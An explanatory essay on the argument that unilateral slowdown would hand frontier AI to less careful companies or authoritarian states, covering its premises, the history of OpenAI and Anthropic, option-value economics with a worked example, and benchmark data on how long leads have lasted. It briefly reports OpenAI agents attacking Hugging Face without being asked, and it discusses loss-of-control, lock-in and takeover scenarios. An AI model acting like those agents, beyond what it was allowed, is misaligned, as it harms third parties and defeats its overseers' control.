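# Would Slowing Down Hand Frontier AI to Less Careful Developers? The Argument That Restraint Has an Irreversible Cost

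## What is the argument that holding back hands AI to less careful developers?

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are behind, but how far is uncertain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published in May, put the gap at "at least several months".

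People who run these companies say openly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Terrorists might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a developer might lose control of a model that pursues goals nobody meant to give it. One response is *restraint*, which covers any choice to develop or deploy AI more slowly than one could, from a short delay to a full stop. A *pause* stops capability development for a time, while *pacing* slows it without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing rather than a pause. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators checking. Restraint is *unilateral* when one developer or one state holds back and its rivals do not.

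Many of the same people add that they cannot hold back alone. If they did, they say, they would permanently lose the lead to a *less cautious actor*, meaning a rival with weaker safety measures, and the world would face the same dangers with a worse developer in front.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Developers usually make the case in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five premises.

1. Restraint by one developer does not slow the others enough. Rivals have their own chips, staff and money and go on using them. The evidence lies in what happened when a leader did hold back.
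2. The lead therefore passes to a rival. A short delay might cost the leader only part of its margin, so this turns on how long leads in frontier AI have lasted.
3. The developer that held back cannot regain the lead in time to matter. Testing this takes a clear sense of "irreversible", and an answer to whether AI that improves AI could make a lead permanent.
4. The rival is less careful, or has worse values. These are separate charges. A rival may mean well and test its models badly, or test them thoroughly and then use them to oppress people. Whether either charge is fair depends on who would actually take over.
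5. The harm from the handover exceeds the risk that restraint would have avoided. Here one has to ask how much a careful developer reduces risk by staying in front, and how the danger of racing compares with the danger of losing the lead.

Conclusion: a careful developer should not hold back alone.

The word "alone" matters because a developer could instead promise restraint that holds only while its rivals do the same, or only while its lead is large enough. If such a *conditional commitment* can work, a developer can accept all five premises and still slow down.

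Most of the premises are also matters of degree, and people who use the argument seldom say how much restraint they have in mind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a promise that Anthropic made in November: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research into more capable ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. So a company that makes the argument also practises a little unilateral restraint. This is consistent, since a leader can be delayed by two weeks without necessarily losing its place. The argument therefore rules out, at most, unilateral restraint that lasts longer than the lead.

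### What a lead is made of

*Compute* is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Models have improved quite predictably as developers used more of it. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic listed training data, computation and better algorithms as the main ingredients of progress, and said some of its staff had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that help them find better algorithms.

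A rival that is short of chips therefore cannot easily overtake a leader that has slowed. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China for this reason. According to an analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. American developers face no such restriction, so a leader that slows has no comparable protection against American rivals.

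*Diffusion* narrows a lead by spreading the leader's methods and capabilities to followers through publication, hiring, copying or theft. One form of copying is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. It attributes their closeness to the frontier to distillation, loopholes in the export controls, and their own talent.

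Diffusion makes it hard to work out how long a leader could pause without losing its lead. People usually quote the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. But the safe length of a pause depends on *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely. Catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the calendar lag. A follower that advances mostly by copying has less to copy once the leader stops, so it may need longer. A follower whose compute is growing fast may cover the leader's last six months of progress in three. Anthropic's "at least several months" is a calendar lag, so it doesn't establish how long an American pause could safely last.

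### A careless company or an authoritarian state

Two different fears fit the five premises. In the company version, a careful lab gives way to a careless one. Anthropic describes this version in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without them, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

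In the state version, democracies that hold back lose ground to authoritarian governments, which nearly always means China. Anthropic made this argument most fully in a May 2026 paper. It argued that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. It also expected that a regime with a new military capability, such as better targeting or control of drone swarms, could field it within weeks. These claims are mainly about values, unlike the company version, which is mainly about caution.

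Either version of the argument can hold without the other. If Anthropic alone stops for three months, OpenAI or another American company might take the lead, and the company version is correct if that company is careless. The United States would probably still be ahead of China, so the state version would not apply. If Congress instead orders every American developer to stop for a year, no American company loses ground to another, so the company version fails. But Chinese developers who started several months behind might well pass them all.

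The remedies differ too. A government can bind every company on its territory, which removes the problem among those companies. The companies would struggle to do this themselves, and Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging" and need government support. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, so they would need an agreement and a way to verify it. But a state can slow its rival down. Washington can tighten export controls to give itself more time for caution, whereas Anthropic cannot cut off OpenAI's chips. An objection that defeats one version of the argument may not affect the other, so it matters which one a speaker is making.

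### Where the argument comes from

The argument predates every current model. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI announced its founding that December.

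OpenAI's founders worried more about Google's power than about sloppy testing. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The founders also planned for restraint. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that might endanger humanity.

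OpenAI had no lead to lose in 2015. It entered the race using the argument that companies now give for staying in it, and this added a competitor. DeepMind kept competing too, and Altman reported hearing that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. Any group that trusts itself more than the current leader can reason the same way. Anthropic's founding team, several of whom had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, started another frontier company with safety as its stated purpose.

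In 2023 Anthropic described the cost of restraint mostly as lost research. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, so researchers who care about safety must work with large ones, and too much caution would leave them studying systems "far behind the frontier". But it acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

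By January 2026 the handover had become the main point of the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, called the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world does better with careful labs at the frontier than if they leave it to developers who care less about safety. Altman's email has the same condition. In both cases the writers assume the technology will arrive whatever they do, and the whole case for taking part rests on that assumption.

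A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic changed its scaling policy because of this argument. Earlier versions had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version replaced this commitment with plans the company expects to carry out by itself, recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally, and a few promises that depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic based the change on a forecast, conceding that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

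A version of the argument about states developed at the same time. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. This is a different reason for wanting a lead. On Aschenbrenner's account, a lead gives the leader extra time, which makes anyone safer only if the leader uses it for safety work instead of further gains in capability. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called on democratic societies to lead in AI so that authoritarian countries could not use it for global military dominance. In January 2026 Amodei named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He then listed AI companies, including his own, as the next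 tier of risk.

Amodei's September 2026 essay favors slowing down. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Two things changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

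That affects the fifth premise, because if a year of delay is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023, a handover has to do more harm to outweigh it. But recursive self-improvement may also increase that harm, since a developer whose models build better models could get far ahead of one that had stopped.

### Slowing down together

Almost everyone who uses the argument also claims to favour joint restraint. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that everyone could end up less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. They thought a pause by a single lab would change which lab was ahead and accomplish little else. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's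 September essay, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported support from major developers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters at the US Congress that he would not use the word "deceleration", but that pacing AI as models grow more capable was "in everyone's interest".

This is consistent, because if every developer slows down, the first premise is false and the others no longer apply. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem", in which each party might prefer that all slow down, but none gains by slowing down first.

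There are exceptions. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the Chinese threat in an essay against AI safety regulation, which would have bound his American competitors equally. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how both men helped spread the idea. Others doubt that the professed willingness is real. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it led the race. A commercial interest is a reason to give little weight to offers of joint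 restraint that require nothing of a developer until rivals accept them, but it does not make any of the five premises false.

Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees more sharply. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He accepts the state version of the argument as a last resort, but rejects the assumption that a rival will behave the same whatever the leader does, because he sees a unilateral pause as a way to bring about a joint one.

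In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes the opposite view, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His other two reasons are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely. These don't depend on rivals, so they would count against a pause even if China and every American company joined it. Favaro and Clark had written in June that they expected Anthropic to join a pause of that kind.

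## In what sense would a lost lead be irreversible?

The argument's third premise is that a developer that held back could not regain the lead in time to matter. This premise needs a stricter idea of irreversibility than the everyday one. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. A month in which a rival had the best model cannot be undone, but nobody would risk a catastrophe to avoid it.

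A lost lead is irreversible if the developer that lost it has no way to regain its position by a specified date at a price it can afford. Recovery is usually uncertain, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about such arguments, distinguishes between an effect that fades by itself and one that someone actively reverses. A rival's lead can end in either way. Its advantage fades as its methods spread, and the former leader can also buy more chips and try to overtake it.

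### Four things people may mean

The mildest kind of lost lead is a *temporary loss*, in which a developer slows down, a rival releases a better model, and the developer later passes the rival again. Companies that start behind do not always stay behind. Anthropic, by Karpf's account, started behind OpenAI and has since passed it. A leader can also pause briefly without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the leader can stop for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it.

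A lost lead is a *costly loss* if the developer can regain it only by giving something up. It may have to outbid the new leader for researchers and chips, or drop the safety work it slowed down to do. Dropping that work would be self-defeating, because a careful developer that becomes careless to catch up has lost its reason for wanting the lead.

Another possibility is a *loss past the deadline*, in which the former leader catches up too late. One developer's AI might at some point become so capable that its owner can settle what happens next, for instance by gaining overwhelming military power. If this *decisive event* comes in 18 months and the former leader needs 24 months to catch up, it will have run out of time. If the event is three years away, the same loss is only temporary. A claim that a lead would be gone for good is therefore partly a forecast of when the decisive event will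 come.

*Lock-in* means that whoever is ahead at the decisive event permanently fixes some outcome for the world, such as who governs or whether people stay in control of AI. A developer can miss the deadline without lock-in if the winner shares its power or others can still constrain it. Whether any mechanism could produce lock-in is a question about AI that improves AI.

The strongest version of the argument needs both a missed deadline and lock-in, but weaker versions need neither. A careless company that led for only six months could cause an irreversible disaster in that time, even if a more careful developer later regained the lead.

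Whether a developer can regain a lead also depends on what the new leader does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each pause and resume at any time. Both have the same top speed, so a firm that has fallen behind can draw level only if the other slows down, which never happens if both always race. But the model also has equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing) in which the leader runs a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. In those equilibria, a firm that lost its place can regain it.

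### Why economists advise waiting

Economists worked out the standard case for caution about irreversible acts in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article published the same year by the French economist Claude Henry considered a developer who could build on wild land now or later but could never restore it. Nobody yet knew how much the land would be worth if left alone. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of building with the average value of preserving, which makes building look too attractive because it ignores what the developer might learn by waiting. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *quasi-option value*.

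The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. If the forest turns out to be valuable, an owner who has waited gets 320 by preserving it and 140 by clearing it. If it turns out to be ordinary, the owner gets 60 by preserving it and still gets 140 by clearing it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who waits but learns nothing does best to preserve the forest, for an average of 190. An owner who learns which kind it is will preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, for an average of 230. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40.

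Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states this as a formula. If $P$ and $D$ are the later benefits of preserving and of developing, then

$$\text{quasi-option value} = E[\max(P, D)] - \max(E[P], E[D])$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the value of the best choice without it. The result is never negative, because an owner who learns something useless can ignore it. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk: a perfectly calm gambler would wait for the same reason. But if no news could change the decision, the value is zero. Where waiting cannot reduce the ignorance, the OECD chapter concludes, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

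The quasi-option value formula measures only what learning is worth to someone who has already waited. It leaves out the losses from delay, so the fact that its result is never negative doesn't prove that waiting never hurts. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates this value of learning from the net value of waiting. Fisher had argued that quasi-option value was equivalent to the option value that investment theorists use. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects Fisher's proof and splits the investment theorists' measure into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. A pause in AI development could therefore have a large quasi-option value and still be a mistake.

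### When waiting also destroys an option

In the forest example, the trees stay where they are while the owner thinks. A frontier developer is more like an owner whose neighbour may clear the forest in the meantime. Building an AI that escapes control is irreversible, but losing the lead by waiting may be irreversible too. The rule "wait before doing what cannot be undone" therefore doesn't settle whether the developer should build or wait.

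Environmental economists have faced the same problem. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions". Society cannot recover the money it spends on cutting pollution, and it cannot fully undo the damage that pollution causes. In the paper's numerical example, a government can adopt a policy costing 2 billion dollars now, or wait ten years to find out how harmful the pollution is. If 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, waiting is better by 87 million dollars. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by 162 million dollars. Only the rate of disappearance differs between the two cases, so the better choice depends on how irreversible the damage is compared with the spending.

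Permanence also has a limited effect in a race between companies. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from a better product, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will then want to stop as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

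### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows which facts matter. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and success by the careful developer is worth 100. If the developer builds now, its safety methods fail with probability 0.2, so building now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80.

If the developer waits and keeps the lead, it finds out whether the methods work. They work with probability 0.8, which leads to a success worth 100. Otherwise, the developer uses what it has learned to repair them, which leads to an outcome worth 90. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98.

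All 18 extra points come from learning, which gives the developer 90 instead of 0 in the one case in five where the methods would have failed. Pindyck found a similar asymmetry in the pollution example, where the value of waiting depends only on the outcome in which the government would regret having acted immediately.

This calculation assumes that the developer could not have made the repair without first finding the fault. Suppose instead that a slower method, worth 90 whether or not the faster one was faulty, had been available all along. The developer could then have got 90 by waiting, without learning anything. By Fisher's formula, only 8 of the 18 points would be quasi-option value, and the other 10 would come from taking longer.

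Now add a rival. If the developer loses the lead while it waits, the rival builds with a 0.4 chance of catastrophe, and the rival's success is worth only 60. The lost lead is therefore worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. If $q$ is the chance of losing the lead, waiting is worth

$$98(1-q) + 36q = 98 - 62q$$

which is more than 80 as long as $q$ is below 18/62, or about 29%.

The calculation so far assumes that a lost lead is never regained. Suppose instead that the developer regains half of lost leads before the decisive event, and is then as well off as if it had never lost them. Waiting is then worth 98 − 31$q$, and the limit on $q$ doubles to 58%. If the developer could regain more than about 71% of lost leads, waiting would be better even if losing the lead were certain. With the same rival and the same dangers, a 50% chance of losing the lead is therefore a good reason to build now if the loss would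 last past the decisive event, but not if half of lost leads are regained before then. How fast leads have changed hands so far is some evidence about which case is realistic.

The limit falls in between, at 45%, if the developer regains half of its lost leads, but only by building in the same rush it had paused to avoid. A regained lead is then worth 80 instead of 98.

The result is just as sensitive to how much developers learn from a pause. If waiting has only an even chance of revealing whether the methods work, the gain with the lead intact falls from 18 points to 9. If a lost lead can't be recovered, the highest chance of losing it at which waiting is still better falls from 29% to 17%. If developers learn nothing by waiting, any chance of losing the lead is a reason to build now. The result also depends on the quality of the rival. If a handover were worth 80, the same as building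 now, waiting would be better unless the loss were certain, and it would hardly matter that the loss was permanent.

### Learning without building

The example assumes that a developer can learn by waiting, but sometimes people learn only by going ahead. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual case for delay can fail when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023 for doing safety research on large models.

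This objection to a pause is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because a developer that stops training new models can still learn from the ones it has built, and can learn more from them than it could have from the weaker models of 2023.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare early and late pauses. A late pause could be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn early may lose its value as the models change. But a late pause leaves earlier development unprotected, and the pause itself may be more dangerous because the developer already has a riskier model. In one calculation, pausing at a milestone called the Automated Coder cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. So a developer that says it will slow down once its models are more informative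 needs to show that the extra learning outweighs the danger of developing those models.

### A lost lead, extinction and permanent misrule

The two losses also differ in what people can do afterwards. If a careful company falls behind a careless one, it loses the option of being first, but governments can still regulate the new leader, competitors can copy the leader's methods, and the leader's staff might refuse to go along. If an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to respond.

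Fudenberg and Koh model the same difference in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A firm's profit shrinks as its rival gets further ahead, but never reaches zero. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them caused it. A developer that rushes to protect its lead therefore also risks losing that lead, along with everything else, in a disaster.

But people might also survive and be unable to respond. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make totalitarian rule last. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find this fear reasonable, given how much such an AI could do to coerce and manipulate people. Dictatorships have often fallen because soldiers or police stopped obeying, and AI could remove that check, as Anthropic's paper on China argued. If it also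 let a regime outlast its founder and hold off every foreign enemy, the main difference between a lost lead and extinction would disappear.

Some people might even prefer extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials who think that way about AI could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

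The worked example gives some idea of how much this reply can achieve. If every success by the rival leads to permanent misrule, and this is exactly as bad as extinction, the rival's success is worth 0 instead of 60. The highest chance of losing the lead at which waiting is still right then falls from 29% to 18%. If permanent misrule is much worse than extinction, say −100, that limit falls to 11%. This is a large change, but waiting is still right when the lead is fairly safe, because building now carries its own one-in-five chance of a final outcome. These figures are only an example, and estimating the real risks is a separate task.

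A rival's success need not lead to permanent misrule. For that to happen, the rival would have to be ahead at the decisive event, want to rule oppressively, face nobody able to stop it, and keep control of its own AI. A developer too careless to control its AI could not use it to rule forever, so the fear of permanent misrule supports the state version of the argument better than the company version, although Musk reportedly feared misrule by a company when he worried about Hassabis.

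A lead held by the right country could still end in permanent misrule. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Anyone who values a rival's success less because of the risk of misrule should also value the careful developer's success less, to the extent they think its own government or executives might abuse the same power.

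## How long have leads in frontier AI lasted?

OpenAI had a clear lead at first. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and other companies took about a year to match GPT-4. Since then, the leading company has changed often, but the United States has stayed ahead of China. Both facts bear on the second and third premises, that a developer loses its lead by slowing down and that it cannot regain the lead in time.

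### Companies

The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI brought out the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, by Epoch AI's reckoning, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch's scores give this record of who held it:

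| From | Models | Company | Scores | Time until another company passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | OpenAI | 137, 143 | 6½ months |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 145 | 2 weeks |
| April 2025 | o3, GPT-5 | OpenAI | 147, 150 | 7 months |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153 | 3 weeks |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 154, 156 | 10 weeks |
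| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 157 | 2 weeks |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 158, 159 | still first in May 2026 |

The company with the top score changed six times in twenty months. Google took the lead three times, and each time OpenAI regained it within about three weeks. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so OpenAI's models must have been nearly finished when Google released its own. Because the table tracks release dates, it probably exaggerates how much the underlying lead moved.

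Many of the margins are also too small to be sure of. For example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored within half a point of each other, and Epoch's error range for each is about ten points wide.

Anthropic never held the top score in this period, but it caught up. In August 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was 5 points below GPT-5, a gap of between four and five months at the frontier's usual pace. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was less than a point below the model OpenAI released on the same day. In April Anthropic gave selected partners a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. An appendix to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% on a test of writing software exploits, but GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles. Karpf judged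 in September that Anthropic was winning, a year after it had been months behind.

Not every company that fell behind has caught up again. Elon Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but GPT-5 passed them both a month later. The French company Mistral was about ten months behind in May 2025. In late November 2026, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American frontier companies. The lead has changed hands quickly, but within a small group of companies.

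The companies that caught up after falling behind had all kept training new models as fast as they could, so their recoveries are only indirect evidence about whether a developer that deliberately holds back could do the same.

### The United States and China

The American lead has been more stable. Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

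CAISI runs its own tests and gets similar results. It estimates each model's ability using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for which tasks the model solves and how hard they are. It then looks for the American model with the same estimated ability and compares release dates. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December.

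Anthropic summarizes other people's estimates of the lead as "at least several months" and calls them "necessarily uncertain". Kyle Chan gave almost the same figure, "several months or more", in testimony to a House committee in April.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had "reset the AI race overnight". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

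Government testers were less impressed with Kimi K3, though they tested only its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never managed to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind in overall ability, and at least four. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on benchmarks at some expense to its general ability.

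By late November, discussion had shifted to a widening gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates disagree partly because analysts convert scores into months in different ways. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst can measure the lag from the next weaker frontier model, which overstates it, or from the next stronger one, which understates it. The third way is to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare the lines.

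The estimated lag for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That was more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Drawing a straight line between those two models gives a lag of just under seven months.

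News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index in April. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) both described a record low, which the latter put at around 3% in October. But a percentage can't be converted into time without knowing how fast the score is rising. Kimi K2.6 scored only 4% below GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, but was still five to eight months behind.

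The size of the measured lead also depends on the test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which is too close to show much of a difference. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train on it. Z.ai had rated the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that had not leaked.

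Estimates that rely on public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch's figure the previous October was three months.

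They also put the average gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking, giving models 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each. It then matched each open model to closed ones with a similar success rate. It found that GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Clark reported that the gap was wider on long attacks that combine many skills.

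Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight gap overlaps with the national one. But Anthropic sees signs that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed. If that continues, the open-weight gap could overstate how far behind China is.

Open weights also matter to the handover argument because nobody can recall them once they are published, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. Users can also remove the safeguards from open weights. So even if the most careful developer keeps its lead, anyone can get a model about as good as the one that developer had half a year earlier.

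### Compute and "secret sauce"

Why do some leads last longer than others? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

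$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{residual}$$

where $y$ is the model's score as a fraction and $C$ is its training compute. The period term captures methods that the whole field had learned by then. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever one company consistently does better than others with the same compute. The residual is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

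Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while progress in methods that all developers shared was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A company's own methods added little to the top scores.

Away from the frontier, methods mattered a great deal. Some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others, meaning they needed as little as one sixty-first of the compute for the same score. Microsoft was the most efficient. DeepSeek, often praised for its efficiency, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the typical small developer. Two models from the same developer could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

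The study counts training on the outputs of a stronger teacher model as "secret sauce", so a company that copies well can look as efficient as one that invents. The study covers only the first six months of reasoning models. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute explained about three quarters of frontier performance, less than on the first.

If these results still hold, a developer that pauses training but keeps its chips still has most of what it needs to return to the frontier. Its secret methods would protect it less, because they matter most for building small, cheap models and because other companies eventually learn many of them.

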